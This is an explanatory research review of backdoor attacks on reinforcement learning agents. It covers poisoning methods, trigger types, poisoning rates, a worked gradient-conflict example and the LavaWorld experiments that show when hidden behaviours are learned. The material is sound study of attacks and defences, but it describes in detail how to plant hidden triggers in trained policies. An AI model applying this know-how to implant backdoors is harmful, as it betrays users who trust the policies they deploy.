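# Learning backdoor triggers in reinforcement learning when triggered and clean observations look alike

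## Policies, backdoors and triggers that look ordinary

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Its policy is the learned mapping from observations to actions. A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a trained policy that appears only when the observations contain a particular signal, called the trigger. A backdoored policy performs its task normally during a clean episode, which is a run without the trigger. When the trigger is present, the policy does something its user never asked for, such as steering into an obstacle.

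Someone who can influence training has to plant the backdoor. *PNAct* (2025), a study of backdoors in safety-constrained agents, describes the usual situation, in which a user pays another party to train the policy or downloads a trained one from a third-party platform. An attacker who controls training can still fail, because the policy has to learn to tell triggered observations from clean ones, and it may not when the two look nearly the same.

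### An agent in a room with lava

MiniGrid, an open-source library of small grid worlds maintained by the Farama Foundation, has a task that is a convenient example, partly because several backdoor experiments use versions of it. According to Farama's documentation page, *Crossing*, the agent must reach a green goal square in the far corner of a room by passing through the single gap in a strip of lava. Touching lava ends the episode. In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) let their agent turn left, turn right or move forward. Reaching the goal at step t of at most T gives a reward of 1 − 0.9·t/T, and everything else gives zero. With their limit of T = 250, an agent that arrives after 20 steps receives 0.928.

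A task of this kind is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (where the agent stands, which way it faces, where the lava lies), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the agent is facing lava, the route it took to get there doesn't affect what happens next.

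The agent receives only the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it, so the task is partially observable. Each square is coded as three numbers, which include the type of object and its colour. The formal description therefore also needs a set Ω of possible observations and the probability of each observation in each state. Different states can produce the same observation. For instance, the agent may receive the same block whether the gap in the lava lies just beyond the left edge of the view or just beyond the right. A policy without memory must choose its action from the current block alone, but memory of earlier observations can make up for some of the missing information.

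In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network with parameters θ. Given an observation o, it outputs a probability π(a | o) for each action a. Training adjusts θ. The network uses the same parameters for every observation, so an adjustment made for one observation also changes the output on others.

Most methods decide how to adjust the policy by comparing each action with an average. The value function V is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it keeps following its current policy. Q is the same quantity when the agent first takes a particular action. The action's advantage is the difference, A = Q − V. Suppose the agent is facing lava and is equally likely to move forward, which earns 0, or turn away, which eventually earns about 0.9. Ignoring the discount, V is about 0.45, so moving forward has an advantage of −0.45 and turning away has an advantage of +0.45.

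A policy gradient method moves θ in the direction of the average of A·∇θ log π(a | o). This makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. A second network, the critic, usually estimates V.

Most of the backdoor experiments use one such method, proximal policy optimization, or PPO. Collecting experience is slow, so it is tempting to reuse each batch of data for several updates, but with the plain policy gradient this often changes the policy destructively, as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed. Their remedy tracks the ratio r between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one, and maximises the average of

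min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

with ε set to, say, 0.2. Once r has moved 20% in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further gains nothing. For the agent at the lava's edge, one round of PPO has no incentive to push the probability of moving forward from 0.5 to below 0.4. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version without clipping −0.39. PPO also runs several copies of the environment in parallel and pools their data, which turns out to be handy for anyone who wants to mix clean and triggered episodes. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats all of these methods at book length.

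### Two demands on one policy

An attacker wants the policy to pass for a normal one until the trigger appears. Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, put this in terms of expected total reward. Write R(π, E) for what policy π earns in environment E, π₀ for a normally trained policy, π_b for the backdoored one, and E′ for the environment with the trigger present. The attacker then wants

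|R(π₀, E) − R(π_b, E)| < ε₁, and R(π₀, E) − R(π_b, E′) as large as possible.

The definition also requires |R(π₀, E) − R(π₀, E′)| < ε₂, meaning that the trigger should barely change a normal policy's score. Without this condition, almost any sabotage would count as a backdoor. For example, a pattern of lava that sealed off the goal would ruin every agent's score, whether or not anyone had tampered with its training.

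*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines the two requirements by action probabilities instead of reward. On clean observations, the backdoored policy should give roughly the same action probabilities as a clean policy, and on triggered observations, roughly the same as a target policy the attacker has chosen. The requirement on clean observations is stricter than one based on reward, because two policies can earn the same reward through different actions. The definition also covers attackers who want a specific behaviour and care little about the reward.

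*PolicyGuard* (2026) defines a backdoored policy as a combination of two policies, one that fails "if triggered" and one that wins otherwise. This definition treats the trigger's presence as already known, but a trained agent has to use the same weights both to detect the trigger and to choose an action.

### How the training data carry the backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an image classifier by adding marked images with false labels to the training set. Reinforcement learning has no labels to falsify. The agent produces its own data by acting, and the reward marks its actions as good or bad. Ashcraft and colleagues therefore describe the poisoned environment as an altered copy of the clean one. The set of observations often differs, and in their experience the reward function must differ. In a triggered lava episode, the agent is rewarded for stepping into the lava instead of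 for reaching the goal.

The simplest method treats the clean and hidden behaviours as two tasks for one network. In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, Ashcraft and Karra (2021) ran ten copies of an environment in parallel, eight clean and two triggered, and trained with PPO on all of them at once. They often succeeded when 10% to 20% of the training data carried the trigger (the poisoning rate), and found that the right balance of clean and triggered data was often critical for efficient learning.

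Kiourti and colleagues altered single time steps. When the trigger was present, they set the reward to +1 if the agent took the attacker's chosen action and −1 if it took any other. The penalty matters because the policy learns from advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the average for its state. If every action in a triggered state earned a high reward, the state's value would rise to match, no action would beat the average, and training would not favor the attacker's action. The attack succeeded for a strong attacker, for example a company that the user pays to do the training, who can overwrite the agent's actions as well as its observations and rewards. It also succeeded for a weak attacker, who supplies a tampered environment and controls only observations and rewards.

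### From digits to Atari games

The idea came from image classification. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a standard handwritten-digit classifier with added images that had one bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a false label. Across all 90 pairings of true and false digits, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of marked images. A road-sign detector trained the same way classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square on them as speed-limit signs. It also classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

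The digit trigger was very easy to distinguish from clean data. Gu and colleagues had checked that the corner is dark in every clean image, so the bright pixel never occurred by accident, and the trained network appeared to have first-layer filters dedicated to detecting it. Even so, some of the attacks converged only after the researchers changed training settings such as the step size.

Backdoors in reinforcement learning followed in early 2019, in two papers that appeared weeks apart. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) trained an agent with memory to cross a grid full of holes while observing only the 3-by-3 block around it. A coloured patch, shown for one time step, made the agent head for a different corner for the rest of the episode. The backdoored agents took longer than normal ones to learn a good policy but eventually performed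 comparably.

They also observed false activation, where the hidden behaviour appears in a clean episode. On a 23-by-23 grid without holes, a size absent from that agent's training, the agent went to the attacker's corner in all 1,000 clean trials. An empty grid is identical every time, so the thousand trials amount to one, but a sequence of ordinary observations did trigger the backdoor.

The other paper, *TrojDRL*, used six Atari games and a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the upper left corner of the screen. Kiourti and colleagues could plant a backdoor by altering as few as 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%. The targeted policies then took the chosen action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. In Breakout, a policy trained by the strong attacker lost a life after an average of 24 consecutive triggered states, compared with 723 for a normally trained policy shown the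 same patch. Without the patch, the two policies lasted about equally long, at 660 and 613 states. Smaller patches, which change less of the screen and so keep it closer to a clean one, required more poisoned data.

### Triggers the environment can produce by itself

Ashcraft and Karra distinguish in-distribution triggers from out-of-distribution triggers, which they call simple triggers. Let Ω be the set of observations that the unmodified environment can produce. An in-distribution trigger is a pattern in observations that belong to Ω, and an out-of-distribution trigger is a pattern in observations outside Ω. A grey square in the corner of the Breakout screen is out-of-distribution because the game never draws one. Multiplying every number in the observation by ten also creates an out-of-distribution trigger if the game never generates the resulting values. A Breakout ball at a chosen place,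 with a chosen speed and direction, is in-distribution because ordinary play can produce it. So is a group of lava squares that forms a cross in a room where lava can lie anywhere.

The definition doesn't account for how often a pattern appears. A pattern is either in Ω or not, whether it turns up every minute or once in ten million episodes. Sequences are also a problem, because each observation in a series may be possible even though the series as a whole never happens. Ashcraft and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has defined the concept rigorously.

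This matters in practice first because it affects who can set the backdoor off. Ashcraft and colleagues argue that an out-of-distribution trigger generally requires access to the system somewhere between the sensor and the network, which few attackers would have. That seems too strong as a general rule, given the Post-it note. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, likewise activated a backdoor in a real robot with a printed patch on the floor. Such physical triggers give only partial control, though, because the patch changes the camera image but not the robot's laser distance readings. With an in-distribution trigger, the attacker only has to arrange things that belong in the scene, such as a few obstacles. When several agents share an environment, another agent can supply the trigger by how it moves.

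An observer is also less likely to notice a trigger that looks ordinary. A bystander might wonder about a strange sticker on the floor, but probably not about two boxes where boxes are often found. Ashcraft and Karra hypothesised, but did not test, that automatic detectors would struggle too, because they typically look for anomalies. However, an ordinary pattern can also appear by chance and activate the backdoor when the attacker doesn't intend it. If this happens while the user is still testing the policy, the user may see the hidden behaviour and discard the policy.

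Being in-distribution is different from resembling clean data. Resemblance is how close triggered observations are to clean ones in the numbers the policy receives. One altered pixel can lie outside Ω and still leave the observation almost unchanged. An arrangement of obstacles can lie inside Ω and still differ markedly from nearly everything the agent normally encounters. Natural triggers are often close to clean observations because they consist of the same elements, but how close depends on the environment.

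If the same observation occurs in both clean and triggered episodes, a policy without memory must respond to it identically in both and cannot meet both demands. Some of the theory excludes this case by assuming that clean and triggered states never coincide. If the observations differ even slightly, a policy that meets both demands exists in principle, but training may not find it. A lava agent's view consists of 147 numbers, and a cross of lava squares may change only a handful of them. Training rewards the agent for keeping off those squares in clean episodes and for stepping onto one in triggered episodes, and a single set of weights has to learn both behaviors.

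## Why similar observations pull training in opposite directions: an example by hand

A network for the lava room has too many weights to work through by hand, so this example uses a policy with two weights and a single choice to make. Similar observations also pull this policy's training in opposite directions.

### A policy with two weights

Each episode lasts one step. The agent receives z, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent, and picks action 1 with probability

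σ(w1 + e·w2·z), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability, so σ(0) is 0.5 and σ(4) is about 0.98. The weight w1 acts in every episode, and w2 only in triggered ones. The constant e measures how visible the trigger is. At e = 1 the trigger is easy to see, at e = 0.1 the triggered observation almost matches the clean one, and at e = 0 the two are identical.

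The agent gets a reward of 1 for action 1 in clean episodes and for action 0 in triggered episodes, and 0 otherwise. The trigger appears in a share q = 0.2 of the training episodes, a value that Ashcraft and Karra also used.

A policy that meets both demands exists for every e above zero. With e = 1, the weights w1 = 4 and w2 = −8 give a success rate of 98% on both kinds of episode. With e = 0.1, w2 has to be −80 to give the same rate with the same w1. Training starts from w1 = w2 = 0, where the agent picks each action half the time.

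### Two gradients that almost cancel

The clean success rate is σ(w1), and the triggered success rate is 1 − σ(w1 + e·w2). The slope of the sigmoid at zero is 0.25, so at the start of training the gradients with respect to (w1, w2) are

clean: 0.25·(1, 0)

triggered: −0.25·(1, e)

The cosine of the angle between two gradients is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Here it is −1/√(1 + e²), which is −0.71 at e = 1 and −0.995 at e = 0.1. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting when this cosine is negative.

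The minus sign in the cosine comes from the rewards. The policy's output before the sigmoid, w1 + e·w2·z, does not depend on them. Its gradient is (1, 0) for the clean observation and (1, e) for the triggered one, and the cosine between these is +1/√(1 + e²). In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) show that, in general, the dot product of two loss gradients is the dot product of the output gradients multiplied by the derivative of each loss with respect to its own output. Training on one of two similar observations therefore helps the other if both losses fall when the output rises, but harms it if one loss falls and the other rises.

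*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) gives the equivalent rule for a policy gradient step. A small update on one input changes the log-probability of an answer to another input by the step size times the advantage times the product of the two log-probability gradients. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a 2025 thesis, treats the product of output gradients as a measure of how similar two inputs are for a particular model. Two images that differ in one pixel may be less similar by this measure than two that differ in many.

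The training gradient is the weighted sum of the two gradients. For w1 it is 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.15, and for w2 it is −0.2 × 0.25 × e = −0.05e. The trigger's effect on the output is e·w2, so it changes at a rate of −0.05e². One factor of e comes from the gradient on w2, and the other comes from the policy multiplying w2 by e to compute the output.

| At the start of training | e = 1 | e = 0.1 |
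|---|---|---|
| Cosine between clean and triggered gradients | −0.71 | −0.995 |
| Cosine between output gradients | +0.71 | +0.995 |
| Rate of change of the trigger's own effect, e·w2 | −0.05 | −0.0005 |
| Rate of change of the output in triggered episodes | +0.10 | +0.1495 |

Making the trigger ten times fainter therefore slows its effect a hundredfold. In the last row, the output in triggered episodes rises in both cases, although it should fall, because the clean episodes, which are the majority, raise w1 faster than the change in w2 can lower the output. With q = 0.2, this output falls from the start only if e is above √3, or about 1.7.

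The size of the slowdown depends on the optimiser. Adam, a common choice, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. This roughly cancels one of the two factors of e and leaves a tenfold slowdown.

### Noise on the shared weight

Real training estimates the gradient from sampled episodes. REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action. At the start of training, that gradient with respect to w1 is +0.5 for action 1 and −0.5 for action 0.

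On clean data alone, half the episodes give an update of 0.5 and the rest give 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the variance is 0.0625. In the mixture, 40% of episodes give +0.5, 10% give −0.5 and 50% give 0, so the mean drops to 0.15 and the variance rises to 0.1025. The variance divided by the squared mean is 1 for clean data and about 4.6 for the mixture. The number of episodes needed for a given signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to this quantity, so learning w1 to the same precision takes about 4.6 times as many episodes with the mixture.

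Methods that use advantages reduce this noise but don't remove all of it. Subtracting the average reward of 0.5 makes every clean episode give an update of exactly +0.25, whichever action the agent takes. In the mixture, the one episode in five that is triggered gives −0.25 instead. This leaves a variance of 0.04, all of it because clean and triggered episodes give updates of opposite sign.

None of these numbers contains e, so the noise is just as strong for an obvious trigger as for a faint one, but it lasts longer when the trigger is faint. With a large e, w2 soon determines what the agent does in triggered episodes, and once the agent handles them correctly, they hardly affect w1. With a small e, w2 can't do this, and triggered episodes keep pulling w1 in the wrong direction.

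### When clean behaviour is learned first

As w1 grows, the sigmoid flattens. At w1 = 4, with w2 still near zero, its slope is 0.0177, so the triggered gradient is about 14 times smaller than at the start. The agent now picks action 0 in fewer than 2% of triggered episodes, so it rarely receives the reward that would make that action more likely.

At e = 1, the policy overcomes this. When training follows the exact gradient, the triggered success rate falls from 50% to about 25% while the clean rate climbs to 90%. The triggered rate then recovers, because the policy has little left to learn from clean episodes and a lot left to learn from triggered ones.

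At e = 0.1, training doesn't get past this stage in any practical amount of time. When w1 reaches 4, the trigger changes the output by only about −0.013. Clean and triggered episodes lie on almost the same part of the sigmoid, so their gradients shrink together and the clean ones still outnumber the triggered ones four to one. The triggered gradient can outweigh the clean one only when the two outputs differ by about 1.4. By then w1 has reached about 160, and the chance that the agent tries action 0 in a triggered episode is below one in 10⁶⁰.

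The outcome depends on the share q. With q = 0.5, the two pulls on w1 cancel at the start, and the trigger's effect can slowly build up before the policy saturates. This dependence fits the sensitivity to data balance that Ashcraft and Karra reported.

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analysed a similar example. Their agent faces two situations, each with its own correct action. The policy has one weight for each situation and one that both share. The cosine between the two situations' gradients is −1/2 throughout training. Each gradient is proportional to J(1 − J), where J is the success rate in that situation, so it is zero when the agent always succeeds and when it always fails. Performance often improves in one situation while it gets worse in the other, and learning then stalls on a plateau until the second recovers. In their simulations from a poor start,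 20% of runs crossed a plateau where progress slowed to a rate of 10⁻⁵ or less. Giving each situation its own network removed the problem.

Supervised learning did too, with the same shared weight and the same cosine. Its gradient is proportional to 1 − J, so it is largest when the policy is most wrong. If the two-weight policy learned from labels instead of rewards, the triggered gradient at w1 = 4 would be about twice as strong as at the start, whereas with reinforcement learning it is 14 times weaker than at the start. This may partly explain why a false label can teach an image classifier a one-pixel trigger so reliably.

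### A critic that cannot tell the cases apart

PPO's critic, which predicts the return, has the same trouble. Suppose it can't distinguish clean from triggered episodes, whose average returns are G_c and G_t. Its best single prediction is (1 − q)·G_c + q·G_t, and the error of that prediction has variance

q(1 − q)·(G_c − G_t)².

At the start, both averages are 0.5 and the error is zero. Once the agent succeeds in 98% of clean episodes and 2% of triggered ones, the critic predicts 0.79 for both, and the variance is about 0.15.

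In a one-step task, a wrong prediction by the critic adds noise but leaves the average gradient unchanged. Over many steps it can do more damage, because PPO usually estimates advantages partly from the critic's predictions for later states. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) analyzes in closed form a critic that receives the same observation in different states. The critic's bias shifts the points where learning settles, and giving the critic the full state removes this shift entirely. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) proves that access to the state eliminates the error term caused by confusing states, although the error from fitting the policy gradient may grow. Both results concern states that the critic cannot distinguish at all. If e is small but above zero, a critic with two weights like the policy's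 can learn the difference, but at a rate that again contains e².

### A limit when observations overlap

So far, clean and triggered observations have differed at least slightly. When they overlap, a policy without memory cannot fully meet both demands. For a one-step choice, the exact limit is easy to prove.

Let P_c(o) and P_t(o) be the probabilities of observation o in clean and triggered episodes, and let f(o) be the probability that the policy picks action 1 after o. The clean success rate is the sum of f(o)·P_c(o) over all observations, and the triggered success rate is the sum of (1 − f(o))·P_t(o). Added together, they give

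1 + Σ f(o)·(P_c(o) − P_t(o)).

Since f(o) lies between 0 and 1, this is largest when f(o) = 1 wherever P_c exceeds P_t and f(o) = 0 everywhere else. The sum then equals the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |P_c(o) − P_t(o)|. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Therefore

clean success rate + triggered success rate ≤ 1 + total variation distance.

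If the clean and triggered distributions are identical, a policy that succeeds in 90% of clean episodes can show the hidden behaviour in at most 10% of triggered ones. In the two-weight example, the distance between the distributions is 1 for every e above zero, so the limit excludes no combination of these two rates, and the only difficulty at e = 0.1 is in learning.

Sensor noise connects the two problems. Suppose the agent receives e·z plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. At e = 1, the triggered and clean distributions barely overlap. At e = 0.1, the distance between them is 0.38, so no policy without memory can do better than 69% on both kinds of episode at once. Memory can raise this limit because several noisy readings separate the two cases better than one.

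### Interference between tasks

Researchers who train one network on several tasks have studied this kind of conflict for years. Yu and colleagues argued in 2020 that conflict alone is harmless, because the average gradient still improves the average objective. They argued that it does harm when one task's gradient is also much larger than the other's and the objective curves sharply, so that a step improves the dominant task less than the gradient predicts and worsens the other task more.

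Their remedy, gradient surgery, leaves compatible gradients alone. If two gradients g₁ and g₂ conflict, it replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²)·g₂

and does the same for g₂ with the roles exchanged. This removes the part of each gradient that directly opposes the other. In simulated robot manipulation, one policy trained with surgery solved all ten tasks in a small set and about 70% of a set of fifty. Without surgery, a single policy learned fewer than half of either.

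For the two-weight policy at e = 0.1, surgery changes the first step from (0.15, −0.005) to about (0.002, −0.025). The trigger's own effect then grows five times faster, and the output in triggered episodes moves in the right direction from the start, but w1 moves about 75 times more slowly. Yu and colleagues prove, for two convex objectives, that surgery reaches either the optimum or a point where the cosine is exactly −1 and the combined step is zero. They expected noise in the data to prevent such stalls and did not observe slow convergence in practice. However, their policies received a code identifying the task. In a backdoor, the trigger is the only such label, and when it is faint, the cosine starts close to −1.

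Later results on surgery are mixed. *Recon* (2023) found that it made conflicts only slightly less frequent in some cases and more frequent in others. Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, trained PPO on fifty manipulation tasks. Plain PPO succeeded 63.3% of the time and PPO with surgery 59.7%, with overlapping confidence intervals. A method that instead adjusts the weight of each task reached 74.5%, as did a version of PPO without a critic. The researchers measured conflict mainly in the critic and did not observe it in the policy.

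Larger networks also help. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (2025) found that a wide critic preserved performance on ten tasks even when the policy network was much narrower. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) trained value networks of up to a billion parameters. They found that conflicts became rarer as the networks grew, and suggest that gradient surgery may be unnecessary beyond a certain size. But their networks also received learned task codes, so this doesn't show that size alone would separate two nearly identical observations with opposite rewards.

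Results from language models seem contradictory. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model separately on mathematics, science, logic and code. The four sets of parameter changes from reinforcement learning were almost exactly at right angles to each other, with cosines around 10⁻⁵. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained on mathematics and general chat together and often measured conflict between them. Even with 90% mathematics data, the mixed model did worse than one trained on mathematics alone. Applying gradient surgery separately to each part of the network raised average scores by 4.3 points for one model and 4.5 for another, though applying it to the whole network helped nearly as much.

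Zhu and colleagues compared the total change after separate training runs, while Cai and colleagues compared gradients at individual steps of a shared run in which one task's reward came from a learned model of human preference. Neither study closely matches a backdoor, because a mathematics problem and a programming problem look different enough for a network to adjust to each through largely separate parameters. Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the separation to advantages that sum to zero within each group of attempts, which cancels the average gradient direction. But centring the rewards in this way leaves the cosine in the two-weight example at −0.995.

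Conflict can arise within a single task as well. Bengio and colleagues trained agents on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man and recorded how often the error in the value estimate changed sign between neighbouring moments. Agents with both similar output gradients and frequent sign changes scored much worse. A smaller learning rate reduced the harm but required many more updates. Nguyen and colleagues found a related effect in language models trained on mathematics, which became more accurate on the first attempt. After about 300 steps, however, the models solved fewer problems within 256 attempts than before training, because learning some problems had made correct answers to others less likely.

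### What two weights leave out

The example fixes e in advance, but a deep network learns its own features, which can amplify a faint trigger in later layers. Ashcraft and Karra trained an agent for the Atari game Boxing in which the trigger was a greyed-out corner of the screen. Few pixels changed, yet the agent averaged a score of 52 in clean episodes and −60 in triggered ones. A network can also discard a faint difference in its early layers. Finding out which of these happens requires measuring gradients in real backdoored networks, which a later section covers.

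Exploration is easier for the two-weight agent than for a lava agent. The two-weight agent finds the rewarded action on half of its first attempts, while a lava agent has to reach a particular square to learn that stepping there is rewarded, and random movement may seldom take it there. The example also makes exploration harder than it is in many training programs, which add a bonus for unpredictable actions. The bonus keeps the agent trying the unlikely action and would prevent w1 from growing anywhere near 160.

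Real episodes have many steps, and the trigger may be in view for only a few of them. Triggered episodes then also contain many observations that call for ordinary behaviour, so the share of training data for the hidden behaviour can be far below q. But once the agent begins to act on the trigger, it goes to different places, and its observations there may be much easier to tell apart from clean ones than the first triggered observations were.

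## The lava grid: an artificial trigger and a natural one

Between 2020 and 2025, a group at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory trained neural networks on mixtures of clean and triggered episodes, at first with artificial triggers and later with natural ones. Much of this work supplied models to TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA. TrojAI needed models with backdoors because it asked outside teams to detect them (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*).

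### Winning and losing at Boxing

The method began with the Atari game Boxing, in which a player scores by landing punches. In *The TrojAI Software Framework*, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) gave their agent seven numbers from the game's memory (the clock, both scores and both boxers' coordinates) for each of four time steps. Their trigger added 100 to every number, wrapping around to 0 after 255. In triggered games they also reversed the sign of the reward, so the agent was rewarded for losing.

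The researchers ran eight clean copies of the game and two triggered ones in parallel. Each round of PPO pooled 128 time steps from every copy, 1,280 in all, of which 256 were triggered. The network therefore trained on both behaviours in every round and never had long enough to forget one while learning the other. After 21.5 million frames, or about 17,000 rounds, the agent met the researchers' target of an average score above 50 in clean games and below −50 in triggered ones. Over 100 final games of each kind, it averaged 52.22 and −62.69.

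Ashcraft and Karra reused this method in 2021 with a trigger that multiplied the memory values by 10, modulo 255. After 21 million frames, the agent scored 52 in clean games and −66 in triggered ones. Their other Boxing agent, whose trigger greyed out a corner of the screen, needed 25 million frames. The trigger that changed nearly every number therefore took about as long to learn as the one that changed a small patch, although the two agents had different networks and inputs.

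### A cross in a river of lava

Ashcraft and Karra's natural trigger was a cross or T made of lava, which required no tampering with the observations. Their environment, Parameterized LavaWorld, adds a separate line of three lava squares to the "river" of lava in MiniGrid's Crossing task. They could set the positions of the river, its gap and the extra line for each episode, and the trigger formed when the extra line met the river. Once the agent had the pattern in view, it earned a reward only by entering one of the pattern's squares.

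The agent had no memory and used a convolutional network, which scans its input with small filters and so can recognise a shape in different places. After 40 million frames, it reached the goal in 97 of 100 clean episodes and entered the pattern in 94 of 100 triggered ones. Ashcraft and Karra believed basic tuning could raise both figures.

Both figures are for a single agent, so they show that a network can learn this trigger, but not how often training succeeds. The eight-to-two split doesn't apply here either, because the trigger was active in all ten copies of the environment. Ashcraft and Karra don't report the share of episodes in which the cross came into view.

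Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), at the Alan Turing Institute, later reused the environment to study defences in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*. They trained one normal and one backdoored agent for 60 million frames. Both agents succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 clean episodes, so the backdoor did not visibly reduce performance on the clean task. The paper gives no success rate for triggered episodes, so it replicates only the clean-task half of the original result.

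### LavaWorld: shifting every number

By 2025, Ashcraft and colleagues had trained enough agents to count failures as well as successes. They compared several environments, two of which use lava. One of these, LavaWorld, is the ordinary Crossing task with an artificial trigger.

The agent sees a grid of 7 by 7 squares, each encoded as three numbers that are normally small. Farama's *Source code for minigrid.core.constants* lists object types from 0 to 10, colours from 0 to 5 and door states from 0 to 2. An empty square has type 1, the goal 8 and lava 9. In triggered episodes, the researchers either added a fixed number between 20 and 200 to every value or multiplied every value by a fixed number between 10 and 24, then took the result modulo 256. For example, adding 100 changes the type number for lava to 109 and for an empty square to 101.

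In triggered episodes, reaching the goal gives no reward, and entering any lava square gives a positive reward that shrinks with time. The formula Ashcraft and colleagues print would instead give zero reward for lava, because it changes only rewards that are already positive. But their text describes lava as the rewarded target, as do Reese and colleagues, and the trained agents did walk into it.

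Running copies in parallel fixes the share of time steps that carry the trigger, but the share of episodes also depends on how long episodes last. Judging by the average rewards of the successful LavaWorld agents, a clean episode took them about 20 steps and a triggered one about ten. With episodes of those lengths, two triggered copies in ten supply 20% of the steps but about a third of the episodes.

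### Randomized LavaWorld: a cross among scattered squares

Randomized LavaWorld replaces the river with ten lava squares placed at random on an 11-by-11 grid, always leaving a path to the goal. The trigger is a cross of five lava squares, made up of a centre square and the four that share a side with it. Random placement can also produce this cross in a clean room, but rarely. If the outer ring of the grid is wall, as is usual in MiniGrid, lava can occupy 79 squares, and roughly one clean room in 1,900 contains a cross.

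For the triggered copies, the researchers inserted the cross in or near the agent's view. Otherwise the agent might reach the goal without facing the cross, and going to the goal would then be correct even though the episode counted as triggered. They also recorded whether the agent had seen the cross and scored each episode accordingly.

This rule probably explains why normally trained agents, which had never received a reward for entering lava, still "succeeded" in about a quarter of triggered episodes. In those episodes, they likely reached the goal without seeing the cross. If backdoored agents missed the cross equally often, their reported triggered success rate of 93% corresponds to a success rate of about 91% in the episodes where they did see it.

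The researchers began training with only clean episodes, in a 7-by-7 grid with five lava squares. When the average reward reached 0.8, they switched to the full grid and the eight-to-two mixture. They found that this progression from easy to hard, called a curriculum, made training easier and more efficient, though they thought it probably wasn't necessary.

That differs from the two-weight example, where learning the clean behaviour first left almost no gradient for the hidden one, partly because a lava agent has more to learn than a single choice. It must recognise lava and steer around a room, and both skills are also useful in triggered episodes. The switch also comes early, at an average reward of 0.8. This corresponds to success in roughly 85% of episodes, when the factor J(1 − J) from the earlier analysis is still about half its maximum.

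### Selected models and all runs

Ashcraft and colleagues' tables of success rates cover selected models that had already learned both behaviours, so high averages are to be expected. For LavaWorld, they stopped training a backdoored model once it passed 98% in clean test episodes and 95% in triggered ones, and they examined 119 such models. For Randomized LavaWorld, they examined models trained on the cross that had reached at least 90% on both.

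The convergence rates cover all runs, including those with other triggers, network designs and training settings. Here a run counts as successful if it reaches 95% on the behaviour being measured.

| | LavaWorld | Randomized LavaWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Selected backdoored models: clean success rate | 98–99% | 100% |
| Selected backdoored models: triggered success rate | 98% | 93% |
| All normal runs: learned the clean task | 415 of 450 (92.2%) | 496 of 496 (100%) |
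| All backdoor runs: learned the clean task | 419 of 450 (93.1%) | 622 of 741 (83.9%) |
| All backdoor runs: learned the hidden behaviour | 242 of 450 (53.8%) | 99 of 741 (13.4%) |

In Randomized LavaWorld, at least 523 of the 741 backdoor runs learned the clean task but not the hidden behaviour. Every normal run learned the clean task, so the difficulty of the room can't explain these failures. The two-weight policy failed in the same way when its trigger was faint.

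Adding a trigger also interfered with the clean task in Randomized LavaWorld, where 119 backdoor runs failed that task and no normal run did. Ashcraft and colleagues' conclusion that adding a trigger did not generally degrade clean behaviour does hold for LavaWorld.

The 13.4% figure understates how many runs produced a working backdoor. The selected models averaged 93% in triggered episodes, so many of them would have missed the 95% threshold. A run that levels off at 93% counts as a failure, just like one that never enters the cross.

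### How much of the gap comes from resemblance

An observation with the cross resembles a clean one more closely than an observation with the LavaWorld shift does. Counting only the type codes, placing a cross on five empty squares changes five numbers by 8 each, a straight-line distance of about 18. The smallest LavaWorld shift changes all 147 numbers by 20, a distance of about 242. Two clean views that each contain five lava squares in different places are about 25 apart, so a view with a cross can be closer to a clean view than two clean views are to each other.

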